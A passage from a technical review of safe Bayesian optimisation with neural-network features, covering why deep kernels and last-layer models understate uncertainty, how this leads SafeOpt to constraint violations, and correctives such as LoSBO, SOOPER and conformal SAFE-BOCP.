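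The method does not extend to a general network. It relies on length scales having an order, so that the standard deviation at their lower limits, multiplied by G, covers every case in between. Network weights have no such order, because increasing a weight can move some inputs together and others apart. Capone and colleagues also note that their approach has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, the setting of the SafeOpt guarantee.

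*Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making* stays in that setting because it learns its weighted sum of base kernels from earlier tasks. The kernel doesn't depend on the new task's noise, so the martingale argument holds. The difficulty is ensuring that the learned kernel keeps every base kernel needed to represent the new function.

The proof therefore assumes a finite list of base kernels with finite-dimensional features. Each relevant kernel must contribute enough to be detectable, and the data from earlier tasks must cover their inputs well enough. The loss from not knowing the kernel then shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the total number of earlier readings, so four times as much data roughly halves it. But a general network has no such list. Training creates new features, and no weighting of existing kernels can restore a distinction that all of them miss.

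### One fixed kernel for a whole class of networks

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) uses a different approach that permits retraining on all the data. Let g(x, θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ. The feature vector of an input x is the whole function θ ↦ g(x, θ). This function gives the network's output at x for every θ, so it doesn't change when training picks a particular θ. The inner product of two such functions is a fixed kernel over inputs.

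Every network in the class belongs to this kernel's RKHS, with norm at most √k_Θ(θ, θ), where k_Θ is a kernel the user chooses over the parameters. If k_Θ(θ, θ) = 1, no network has a norm above 1, and this bound also holds for the true function if it is one of these networks. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network differs from the true function by at most 2β_tσ_t(x) at every input x and in every round t. The theorem does not require a very wide network or lazy training.

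However, the learned features do not narrow the interval. For networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, Oliveira replaces the class's own kernel with a larger Matérn kernel on the raw inputs and computes σ from that. The trained network provides the prediction, but the uncertainty shrinks no faster than an ordinary kernel method's. Because the bound covers every network in the class, a class flexible enough to fit noise must have wide intervals.

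The user would also need the factor by which to enlarge the Matérn kernel. Oliveira proves that a finite factor exists but doesn't give its value. With a Matérn kernel over the parameters, the factor depends on derivatives of the network's output up to an order greater than half the number of parameters. For a network with 1,000 parameters, that order is above 500. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a regularised loss, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

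In Oliveira's experiment, a tanh network of width 32 generated the true function on a grid of 41 points. Over 300 rounds, the algorithm selected the best point repeatedly in most of the ten runs, but rarely or never in some. It used no explicit uncertainty estimate, so the experiment did not test the coverage of the intervals.

The proof also requires that training labels not depend on later readings. Some optimisation methods label a reading as good or bad by comparing it with a threshold, then recompute the threshold as new readings arrive, which can change old labels. Oliveira points out that this can break the martingale argument. The regret theorem therefore uses the raw readings as labels. It also applies only to a finite set of inputs.

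## Why learned features report too little uncertainty

The confidence bound stops applying when the features depend on the measurements it covers, and σ could then be too large or too small. With learned features it is often too small, partly because of how networks are trained. Deep kernels are often trained by maximising the marginal likelihood, while a Bayesian last layer usually uses features from a network trained to minimise its prediction errors. Both objectives depend only on what the network computes at the training inputs, so neither gets worse if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

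### How the marginal likelihood rewards correlation

The marginal likelihood is reputed to prevent overfitting because it balances a data-fit term against a complexity term, the log-determinant, which penalises overly flexible kernels. This usually works well when the kernel has only a few parameters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) argues that it can fail when the kernel contains a whole network.

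Their argument starts from the signal variance v, the overall scale of the kernel, which almost every GP fits to the data. Let K = vC, where C contains the correlations between the function values at the N measured inputs, and let λ = vκ, so that κ is the noise relative to the signal. With M = C + κI, the log marginal likelihood is, apart from constants,

−½ [yᵀM⁻¹y/v + N ln v + ln det M]

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = yᵀM⁻¹y/N. This makes the data-fit term exactly −N/2, whatever features the network has learned, so the objectives of two fully trained models can differ only in N ln v + ln det M. Ober and colleagues reason that v cannot shrink much without worsening the fit, and that training therefore improves the objective mainly by shrinking ln det M.

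The determinant falls as correlations rise. For two inputs with κ = 0.01, it drops from 1.02 at a correlation of 0 to 0.04 at 0.99. High correlations also reduce σ, because a measurement at one input then counts almost as a measurement at the other.

### Experiments with deep kernels

Ober and colleagues first fitted models to a one-dimensional dataset of 200 points. A GP with the squared exponential kernel gave a smooth fit. A deep kernel with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and its correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range. An ordinary network with the same layers, trained on the squared error for the same number of steps, overfitted less. In five runs from different starting weights, the deep kernel's data-fit term settled near −100, the value the formula gives for 200 points.

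The table shows each model's average log-likelihood on the test points of five standard regression datasets. This score is higher for better predictions and falls steeply when a model is confidently wrong. Full-batch training uses all the data in every step, while minibatch training uses a small random subset.

| Dataset | Plain GP | Network, full batch | Deep kernel, full batch | Network, minibatch | Deep kernel, minibatch |
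|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Kin40k | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.14 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel scored below the ordinary network on three of the five datasets, although only the deep kernel has a GP to express uncertainty. On the Boston data, its training error was nearly zero, but its typical test error was 0.41 standard deviations of the target. Its score there was −67.55. If it reported the same standard deviation everywhere, that score would imply a value of about 0.035 in the same units, a twelfth of the typical test error.

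Minibatches improved the deep kernel's test score on all five datasets, even though the training objective ended lower on four of them. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels often work because the randomness of minibatches limits overfitting, not because of a better marginal likelihood.

A test on predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces supports this. A network was trained on 20,000 images, then trained further together with a GP placed on top. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43, but the test score fell from −4.74 to −10.43. Freezing the network and fitting only the GP gave a test score of −5.36 at the larger batch size, though the three runs varied widely. The frozen version still scored 0.82 on its training images, so freezing did not remove the overconfidence. The network and the GP had learned from the same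 images, which splitting the data would avoid.

A fully Bayesian treatment worked best. It samples many networks compatible with the data and averages their predictions, instead of choosing the single network with the highest marginal likelihood. On the one-dimensional data, this removed the jagged fit and made the uncertainty outside the data even larger than the plain GP's. On the face images, an approximate version raised the test score to 0.42 and reduced the test error from 0.38 to 0.16. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the gain was slight. The SafeOpt theorem does not cover an average over many kernels, because it requires a single fixed kernel.

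### The reply from the inventors of deep kernel learning

The team that introduced deep kernel learning answered four years later. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the formula for v but dispute the step after it. The best v is not a constant that one can set aside, because it contains yᵀM⁻¹y and so depends on the kernel and the data. Substituting it into the log marginal likelihood gives, apart from a constant,

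−½ [N ln(yᵀM⁻¹y/N) + ln det M]

and the first part of this again measures how well the kernel fits the data. They add that if the determinant decided everything, the argument would apply to ordinary GPs too. A GP with a squared exponential kernel would then always choose an enormous length scale and its fits would be almost straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

A small calculation shows how much this changes. It again uses 100 readings of pure noise around a true value of 0, now with exactly half of them +1 and half −1, and κ = 0.01. The table compares the two parts of the last formula for three kernels.

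| Measured inputs that the kernel treats as identical | From ln det M | From v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All 100 | 226 | −230 | −5 |
| Those with equal readings | 222 | 196 | 417 |

The determinant favours the second and third kernels almost equally. The data-fit term, which Wilson and colleagues restore, rules out the second because a model that treats all inputs as identical cannot explain why the readings differ. So they are right that the marginal likelihood does not reward correlation indiscriminately.

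But the same part strongly favours the third kernel. A squared exponential kernel on raw inputs usually cannot group inputs by their readings, but a flexible network can, by giving all the inputs with a reading of +1 the same features. At a new input that the network places in this group, the model predicts 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.002, although the true value is 0. Ober and colleagues had described this possibility, writing that a kernel with enough freedom can raise correlations with little damage to the data fit.

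The experiments still show that a deep kernel can reach a higher marginal likelihood while its predictions and uncertainty estimates get worse, because they don't depend on the disputed step. The reply reports no new experiments. The claim that the complexity term alone causes this problem no longer holds.

In their reply, Wilson and colleagues also suggest training everything jointly from the start, training the network first and then fine-tuning it with the marginal likelihood, or training it first and freezing it. They say that minibatches are not often necessary and that full-batch training regularly works well, even in online learning with small datasets. Another option is to train with the conditional marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts some of the data given the rest. In earlier work it improved deep kernels, especially on small datasets. They also suggest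 weight decay, which penalises large weights, and agree that a fully Bayesian treatment could help, though it would take a lot of computation.

They accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data and that, with so many parameters, results depend on the details of training. This is a serious concession for anyone who wants a guarantee, because no one can tell from the training data which details produce valid intervals. Of the procedures they list, only freezing can satisfy the fixed-kernel premise, and only if the GP then uses different data.

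### Feature collapse and networks that preserve distances

Besides making training inputs too similar to each other, a network can give inputs outside the training data nearly the same features as training inputs, which is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, placing a point far from both clusters on top of one of them. A GP on these features has as little uncertainty about the distant point as about the training data. The paper's explanation relies on the same constant data-fit term, so the objection by Wilson and colleagues applies to it too, but the collapse itself was observed.

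They also trained two deep-kernel methods to classify CIFAR-10 images, then tested whether uncertainty was higher for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Without constraints on the network, the method from *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* scored 0.498 and the other method 0.876. With a constraint that preserves distances, both scored about 0.96. The constrained models also used a different and somewhat more accurate architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Still, accurate predictions did not ensure useful uncertainty estimates, since the unconstrained model that scored 0.498 classified 93.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

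The constraint requires, for all inputs x and x′,

α₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ α₂‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

A common way to impose both limits combines residual layers with spectral normalisation. A residual layer outputs its input x plus a learned function g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which ensures that g stretches distances by at most a chosen factor c. If c is below 1, the output distance is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the input distance, and L layers together give α₁ = (1 − c)^L and α₂ = (1 + c)^L. In 2020, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues combined this design with a GP output in a method called SNGP, and van Amersfoort and colleagues adopted the design for deep kernels. *Transformed Latent Variable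 Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to regularise a deep kernel for problems with thousands of outputs.

If the lower limit holds, no two inputs share the same features, so on a finite set of inputs the true function is again in the RKHS of a deep squared exponential kernel. σ also returns to its original value far from the data, as it does for a plain GP. Practical image networks satisfy the limit only approximately. For example, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a network that turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, and no continuous map can do this while giving every possible image different features. They mention reversible networks, which can guarantee the limit but need much more memory and can be difficult to train.

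Preserving distances does not bound the function's norm. With c = 0.5 and five layers, α₁ is 0.031, so two inputs at a distance of 1 may have features only 0.031 apart. A function whose values at those inputs differ by 1 would then need a norm of 32 instead of 1.13. A network that preserved every distance exactly would avoid this, but its kernel would equal the plain one, and the user would again have to guess B for that kernel.

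A tight constraint also removes much of the network's ability to learn which differences between inputs matter. In the earlier image example, brightening the scene slightly and adding a small obstacle both moved the image by a distance of 1. With c = 0.1 and five layers, the feature distance for either change must be between 0.59 and 1.61. At a length scale of 1, the kernel value is then between 0.27 and 0.84 for both, so the network can neither ignore the brightness nor fully separate the obstacle. With c = 0.5 the network has far more freedom, but it can also nearly merge different inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces the difficulty to the constraint's use of a fixed distance between inputs, because a meaningful distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

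### Features that do not vary where data are missing

A Bayesian last layer can report too little uncertainty even if nobody maximises a marginal likelihood. A network trained for prediction needs features that vary with the target across the training data, but its loss does not require them to vary in directions the training data do not cover.

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, f(x) = a · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the second setting x₂ was 0 in every training example. The gradient of the data loss with respect to w₂ is then always zero, so only weight decay changes w₂, shrinking it towards 0. If training ends at a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the last-layer feature is max(0, x₁), which does not depend on x₂. After 100 readings at (1, 0) with λ = 1, the last layer therefore gives σ = 0.10 both at that input and at (1, 5), where no readings were taken.

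The gradients with respect to all the parameters do differ between the two inputs. They are (1, 1, 0) at the measured input and (1, 1, 5) at the new one, and the readings provide no information about the third parameter. A GP with the tangent kernel at the trained parameters therefore gives σ = 0.10 at (1, 0) and σ = 5.0 at (1, 5). With the trained network as its mean, this GP is called the linearised Laplace approximation.

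Having a finite number of features can also make σ too small. Once the measurements cover every feature direction, σ approaches zero at every input, even far from all the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate this with SNGP, which approximates its GP with finitely many random features. In a gap between two groups of training points, SNGP's interval was wide after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as narrow as at the training points. Their own method instead approximates the GP by representing the data with a small number of learned points. This leaves the kernel unchanged, so σ stays large in the gap.

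*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* tries to recover the uncertainty of the earlier layers with little computation. The method approximates the gradients of those layers by a linear function of the last-layer features. This gives a Bayesian last layer with a wider prior over the output weights, and its σ is provably never smaller than that of the standard last layer. On the hardest version of a bandit problem where too little exploration leads to high regret, its normalised regret was 21.8, compared with 55.8 for the standard last layer. In a test where the model was trained on red wines and white wines counted as unfamiliar, it separated the two with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the standard last layer.

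But a wider prior cannot restore a distinction that the features have lost. In the example with one hidden unit, σ remains 0.10 at both inputs. The paper's tables also include a method that uses only the last layer but fits its uncertainty during training. It came close, with a regret of 24.4 and a score of 0.95, so how one fits the last layer may matter as much as whether one includes the earlier layers.

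### Is the last layer sufficient?

In May 2026 another group questioned whether the earlier layers matter at all. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compare the last-layer kernel with the full tangent kernel, in theory and on a wide range of tasks. (The first author is Joseph Wilson, not the Andrew Gordon Wilson of deep kernel learning.)

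Their theory compares the free energy (minus the log marginal likelihood) of the two kernels in randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. When the network is much wider than the number of data points, both kernels can approach the same lowest possible value, about 1.42 per data point, given low noise and suitable regularisation. When data points greatly outnumber hidden units, as is common, only the full kernel can reach it. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer and trains on 1.28 million images. In experiments with trained networks, however, the last layer had the lower free energy.

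This theory provides limited support for confidence intervals. It assumes that the outputs are independent random numbers unrelated to the inputs. It also evaluates kernels by their marginal likelihood, which rose in Ober and colleagues' experiments while test performance fell. The marginal likelihood depends only on kernel values between training inputs, so a σ that is too small elsewhere does not affect it.

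The experiments are stronger evidence. The last layer had a better test log-likelihood than the full kernel on seven of nine regression datasets, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Joseph Wilson and colleagues also tested how well the reported uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones and from unfamiliar images. Neither kernel was consistently better across four image datasets, including ImageNet. On GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the last layer scored 0.82 for separating correct from wrong predictions and the full kernel scored 0.84, a difference within the variation between runs. The last layer took 0.26 hours, compared with 2.55 for the full kernel, and used less than a third of the memory.

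They conclude that a network's uncertainty comes from how it uses its features, not from the features themselves. The image tests included unfamiliar inputs, so the networks' features apparently varied enough there to avoid the failure in the example with one hidden unit. But a tie between two kernels doesn't show that either has valid intervals. Ensembles of separately trained networks, which need far more computation, still performed best on the image tasks where the group had enough computing power to run them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) had similarly found no method based on distances between features that could compete with ensembles.

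### The tangent kernel of the trained network

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tested the linearised Laplace approximation as a replacement for the GP in Bayesian optimisation without safety constraints. Each run started from 20 random measurements. The method matched or beat a tuned GP on two standard functions of two variables. The third problem was to find one particular handwritten digit in the space of 784-pixel images. The GP did about as badly as random search, while the linearised networks came close to the target within a few iterations.

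These results show how quickly the method found good inputs and how accurate its predictions were, but not how often its intervals contained the true values. The method's kernel uses gradients at the trained parameters, so it changes with every retraining, unlike the fixed kernel in the NTK theorems.

Kristiadi and colleagues also describe a failure far from the training inputs. There, a ReLU network is linear along any straight path, so its prediction keeps rising or falling. The standard deviation also grows linearly, which in regression is not enough to offset the change in the prediction. An algorithm that searches for high values may then always choose the most distant input available.

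The safety rule has a similar weakness. If the predicted margin rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and σ by 0.1, then with β = 2.42 the lower limit rises by 0.26 per unit. Beyond some distance, the rule would accept every input in that direction. With a stationary kernel, a GP's mean instead returns to zero and its σ to the prior value as inputs move away from the data.

Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting limits on the inputs and drawing the first measurements at random from the whole permitted range. A safe learner can set limits but can't sample at random from the whole range, since some of those inputs may be unsafe. They also mention restricting the search to inputs near existing data, which would suit safe exploration better.

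### A deep kernel that stayed calibrated

Learned features do not always produce overconfidence. Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, built a deep kernel to predict how 86 nerve cells in a mouse retina respond to natural images. They trained the kernel's features on 490 simulated tasks derived from a theory of what the retina has evolved to do, then froze the features. For each real cell, they fitted only the GP's parameters and a linear layer on top of the features, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

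Across all 86 cells, the deep kernel gave the test responses a higher probability than a GP with the squared exponential kernel did. For the cell that both models fitted best, the plain GP's uncertainty about the function fell almost to zero after 1,400 measurements, even though many measurements lay far from its mean. The deep kernel kept a wider interval that covered much of the data.

This approach is close to the remedy of training the features on one dataset and computing the intervals from another. The kernel is not completely fixed, because the linear layer still depends on the cell's own responses, but that layer can distort the features far less than retraining the whole network could. The probability score rewards accurate predictions as well as well-calibrated uncertainty, and the test images came from the same kind of natural film as the training images, so the result provides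 little evidence about σ at unfamiliar inputs.

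## Constraint violations from overconfident models, and ways to correct the intervals

Poor calibration harms safe exploration only when it leads the algorithm to try an unsafe input. SafeOpt makes this likely because, among the inputs it has accepted as safe, it tends to choose those where the model's uncertainty is highest.

### From a narrow interval to an unsafe trial

The safety rule accepts an input if μ − βσ is at least the threshold. β and σ enter the rule only as a product, so understating σ by a factor of four has the same effect as dividing β by four. Suppose a noise-free measurement at the seed gives a safety margin of 0.5, the kernel is squared exponential with length scale 0.2, and B = 2, so β = 2. The rule then accepts inputs up to 0.05 from the seed. If the model understates σ by a factor of four, the rule accepts inputs up to 0.17 away. At that distance, a function that agrees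 with the measurement and has norm at most 2 can have a safety margin as low as −1.0.

SafeOpt tends to choose uncertain inputs, which usually lie at the edge of the safe set because intervals widen with distance from the data. Suppose the rule has accepted 100 inputs and two of them, both at the edge, are unsafe. A random choice would hit one of the two only 2 per cent of the time, but SafeOpt may well try one next. The unsafe reading corrects the mean nearby but does not widen the intervals, so the model remains just as overconfident at the next edge.

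### Violations with a hand-set multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect with ordinary kernels. Every SafeOpt implementation they knew of set β by hand, often to 2.

They first checked the intervals alone. They generated 100 functions with RKHS norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the function left the interval somewhere in 27 per cent of the datasets on average, but this rate varied greatly between functions. They took the measurements at inputs between 0 and 1 but checked the intervals from −2 to 2, so some failures may lie far from any data.

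They then ran the algorithms themselves on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function. They defined performance as the function's value at the input that is best according to the model, divided by the highest possible value, with both values measured from the safety threshold.

| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
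|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Since the true norm is 10, a valid β is at least 10, and β = 2 makes the interval at least five times too narrow. Even so, only 4 per cent of runs on average had a violation, so the valid interval is far wider than necessary for a typical function. But the guarantee has to cover every function, and on the worst of these 100, β = 2 led to a violation in 29 per cent of runs. An engineer with one machine does not know in advance whether its function is typical or more like the worst one.

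The correct formula does not help if B is wrong. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 13 per cent of runs on the worst function had a violation, although δ was 0.01. With B = 10, there were no violations in a million runs, although δ would have allowed 10,000. This valid version, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, was so cautious that almost a third of its runs never started exploring. Doubling B for extra safety raised that share to two thirds.

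Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the GP out of the safety rule. The user supplies a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at one input, the algorithm accepts any other input for which

y − E − L · distance ≥ h.

With y = 0.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold h of 0, it accepts every input within a distance of 0.2. The GP only decides which accepted input to try next, so β is an ordinary setting that the user can tune during the run. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, rather than with probability 1 − δ.

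LoSBO also performed best in the table, because β = 2 let it explore aggressively within a safe set that did not depend on β. However, Fiedler and colleagues set L 10 per cent above the value they calculated from the true function, which a real user would not know. They have not proved that LoSBO always explores enough, and they suspect that it does not on some functions.

### Violations with learned models

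An ordinary kernel with the wrong length scale resembles the errors of learned features more closely than a hand-set β does. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) tested SafeOpt with a length scale of 2.7 instead of the true 0.9, so the model treated distant inputs as too similar. Measurements were free of noise, and B was the function's norm under the correct kernel. SafeOpt is meant to have no violations, but its average share of unsafe trials stayed above 30 per cent for a considerable part of the run before it fell.

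A larger B did not solve the problem. In a second test, with noisy measurements and 25 trials per run, Zhang and colleagues set B to ten times that norm. SafeOpt still exceeded its permitted failure probability of 10 per cent unless the noise variance was at least 0.1. More noise made SafeOpt safer because it widened the intervals.

The same group also tested SafeOpt on learned features. Following the film experiment of Sui and colleagues, they used a linear kernel on 20 frozen features per film and recommended 100 films to each of ten users. A rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe, and with B = 3, SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films. The features came from other users and the ratings had no noise, so the fixed-kernel and noise premises held. The other two premises, membership in the kernel's function space and the norm bound, were in doubt. A user's whole-number ratings of many films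 are unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of 20 features, and nobody could calculate the right B.

In the space-robot simulations of Lew and colleagues, collisions occurred in 16 per cent of the runs that used random features unable to represent the dynamics. Together with the film test, this is direct evidence that a linear model on unsuitable frozen features can cause constraint violations.

The evidence that retrained features would cause unsafe trials is indirect. A direct test would run SafeOpt on the same functions with a plain kernel and with a deep kernel that it retrains on its own measurements, then count the unsafe trials. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lew and colleagues did this. Ober and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the quality of predictions and uncertainty estimates, but not in safe exploration. The conclusion is inferred from the findings that σ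 is often too small with retrained features and that SafeOpt violates constraints when βσ is too small. This inference is plausible, but it gives no failure rate. The error in learned features may also be concentrated at a few inputs that the features merge, whereas a small hand-set β narrows the interval everywhere.

### Assuming that the model is calibrated

One response to overconfidence is to assume that the model is calibrated. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a sequence of actions and receives a reward and a cost at each step. In the paper, a model of the dynamics is well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state (before noise) lies within βσ of the prediction for every state and action, in every episode. The user therefore assumes the confidence bound that the kernel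 theorem would have proved.

Their theory also makes the usual kernel assumptions that the dynamics belong to a known RKHS with norm at most a known B, and that the noise is Gaussian. The agent also needs a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, that is already safe. This policy serves the same purpose as SafeOpt's seed set.

The algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learning agent propose each action. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the prior policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead. The pessimistic estimate adds λσ to the predicted cost of every future step, where

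λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β/R.

Here γ is the discount factor (not the information gain), d is the number of state variables, R is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum value. For γ = 0.99, d = 4, R = 0.1, C = 1 and β = 2.42, λ is about 7,200. A σ of 0.001 therefore adds 7.2 to the cost of a single step. If the model understates σ by a factor of four, the safety margin is a quarter of what it should be.

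The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. An expected cost is an average, so a budget of 5 would allow one episode in ten to cost 50 if the others cost nothing. SOOPER therefore does not guarantee that every step is safe. Wendl and colleagues leave for later work the problem of constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.

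They also prove a regret bound of order Γ^(7/2)√N for N episodes, where Γ is the information gain. This grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). The squared exponential kernel satisfies this, but the known bound for the NTK does not.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the kernel model with an ensemble of neural networks and used the spread of the networks' predictions as σ. In five simulated tasks, they trained the prior policy on slightly wrong dynamics and continued learning on the correct ones. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in all five tasks. It also stayed within the budget on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions on the car, its reward was roughly double the prior policy's.

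In one test with learned features, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart using only camera images, and its dynamics model worked on the output of a pretrained image network. Costs again stayed within the budget.

These results show that a learned model can support cautious exploration in practice, but they do not test the calibration premise. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues averaged costs over 128 trajectories, which can hide individual unsafe episodes. They describe the ensemble's uncertainty estimates as reliable but report rewards and costs, not how often the true next state lay inside the interval. The prior policy may also account for much of the safe behaviour. In a separate test on the pole task, they varied λ by hand and found that larger values made the agent meet the constraint more reliably. Tuning λ this way has the same problem as setting β by hand, because the user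 discovers that a value is too small only after a violation.

### Correcting the intervals online

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that adjust a model's intervals according to how often they have failed. Zhang and colleagues built an online version into SafeOpt and called the result SAFE-BOCP. It accepts that some trials will be unsafe and controls their share. The user chooses the number of trials T and the largest acceptable share α of unsafe trials, and the algorithm keeps a running score e. For noise-free measurements, each trial has four steps:

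1. Accept the seed inputs and every input whose lower limit μ − βσ is at least 0.
2. Choose one of them by SafeOpt's usual criterion and measure its safety margin.
3. If the margin is negative, raise e by η(1 − a). Otherwise, lower it by ηa.
4. Choose the next β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability e. If e is 0 or less, β is 0. If e is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the seed inputs remain.

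The step size η is a setting, and a is a slightly reduced version of α:

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η)/(T − 1),

where e₁ is the starting score. For T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, a is 0.276. The table follows the algorithm after an unsafe first trial.

| Event | Score e afterwards | β for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe trial | 1.45 | infinite |
| Safe trial at a seed input | 0.90 | 1.64 |
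| Safe trial | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Safe trial | −0.20 | 0 |

After three safe trials, the algorithm again relies on the mean alone. A run of safe trials makes it less conservative because it is designed to keep violations at a permitted rate rather than minimize them.

The proof starts from the fact that an unsafe trial can occur only when e is below 1, so e never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). The number of violations equals aT plus the overall change in e divided by η. Substituting this bound on e and the formula for a gives at most αT violations, or 15 out of 50 in the example.

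This argument doesn't rely on a kernel, a norm bound or the accuracy of σ, so it would also hold for a deep kernel retrained after every measurement, provided the seed inputs really are safe. A poor model only makes the algorithm spend more time at the seed inputs.

The share α can't be arbitrarily small, however. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every α > 0, but their proof requires a ≥ 0, which in the example means α ≥ 0.03. Setting α = 0.01 would allow half a violation over the 50 trials, which the first trial could already exceed. Without assumptions about the function, every step beyond the seed set could be unsafe, so a method that takes such steps has to allow at least one violation.

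When measurements are noisy, a reading just above 0 may come from an unsafe input, so the algorithm counts every reading below a cut-off above 0 as a violation. For 25 trials, normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 and a failure probability of 10 per cent, the cut-off is 0.26. False alarms, which can occur even at seed inputs, only raise β. The guarantee on the share of violations then holds with probability 1 − δ if the noise is independent and there is a known limit on how often large errors occur. The user can estimate this limit from separate noise samples.

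In the noise-free test with the wrong length scale, SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe trials below its target of 30 per cent throughout. It reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible value after 20 trials, whereas SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 per cent after 25. With the correct kernel and a valid B, SafeOpt reached about 83 per cent after 20 trials without a violation, and SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 per cent when up to 10 per cent of its trials were allowed to be unsafe. Allowing violations therefore brought little benefit when the kernel guarantee applied. SAFE-BOCP also met its targets in the film test and in a simulated chemical reactor with temperature and pH as inputs.

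SAFE-BOCP limits the number of violations instead of guaranteeing safety at every step. It does not limit their size, since a margin of −0.01 counts the same as a margin of −5. For a fixed α, the permitted number of violations grows linearly with T. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, where one bad suggestion does little harm, but it is no use for a robot that the first crash would destroy.

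### Error bounds from a Lipschitz constant

A slope limit can also bound the error of a network's prediction. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from a simple bound. Suppose that neither the true function f nor the trained network f̂ has a slope above L, that noise is at most E, and that the network reproduces the reading y at the nearest measured input τ. Then

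|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ 2L‖x − τ‖ + E.

Between τ and x, the function can change by at most L‖x − τ‖, and the network can change by up to the same amount in the opposite direction. With L = 1, E = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, the error is at most 0.5. The bound holds with certainty for every input, even if the network learned its features from the data.

However, the network adds nothing to the safe set. Its prediction at x is at most y + L‖x − τ‖, so subtracting the error bound leaves at most y − E − L‖x − τ‖, the lower limit that LoSBO uses without a network.

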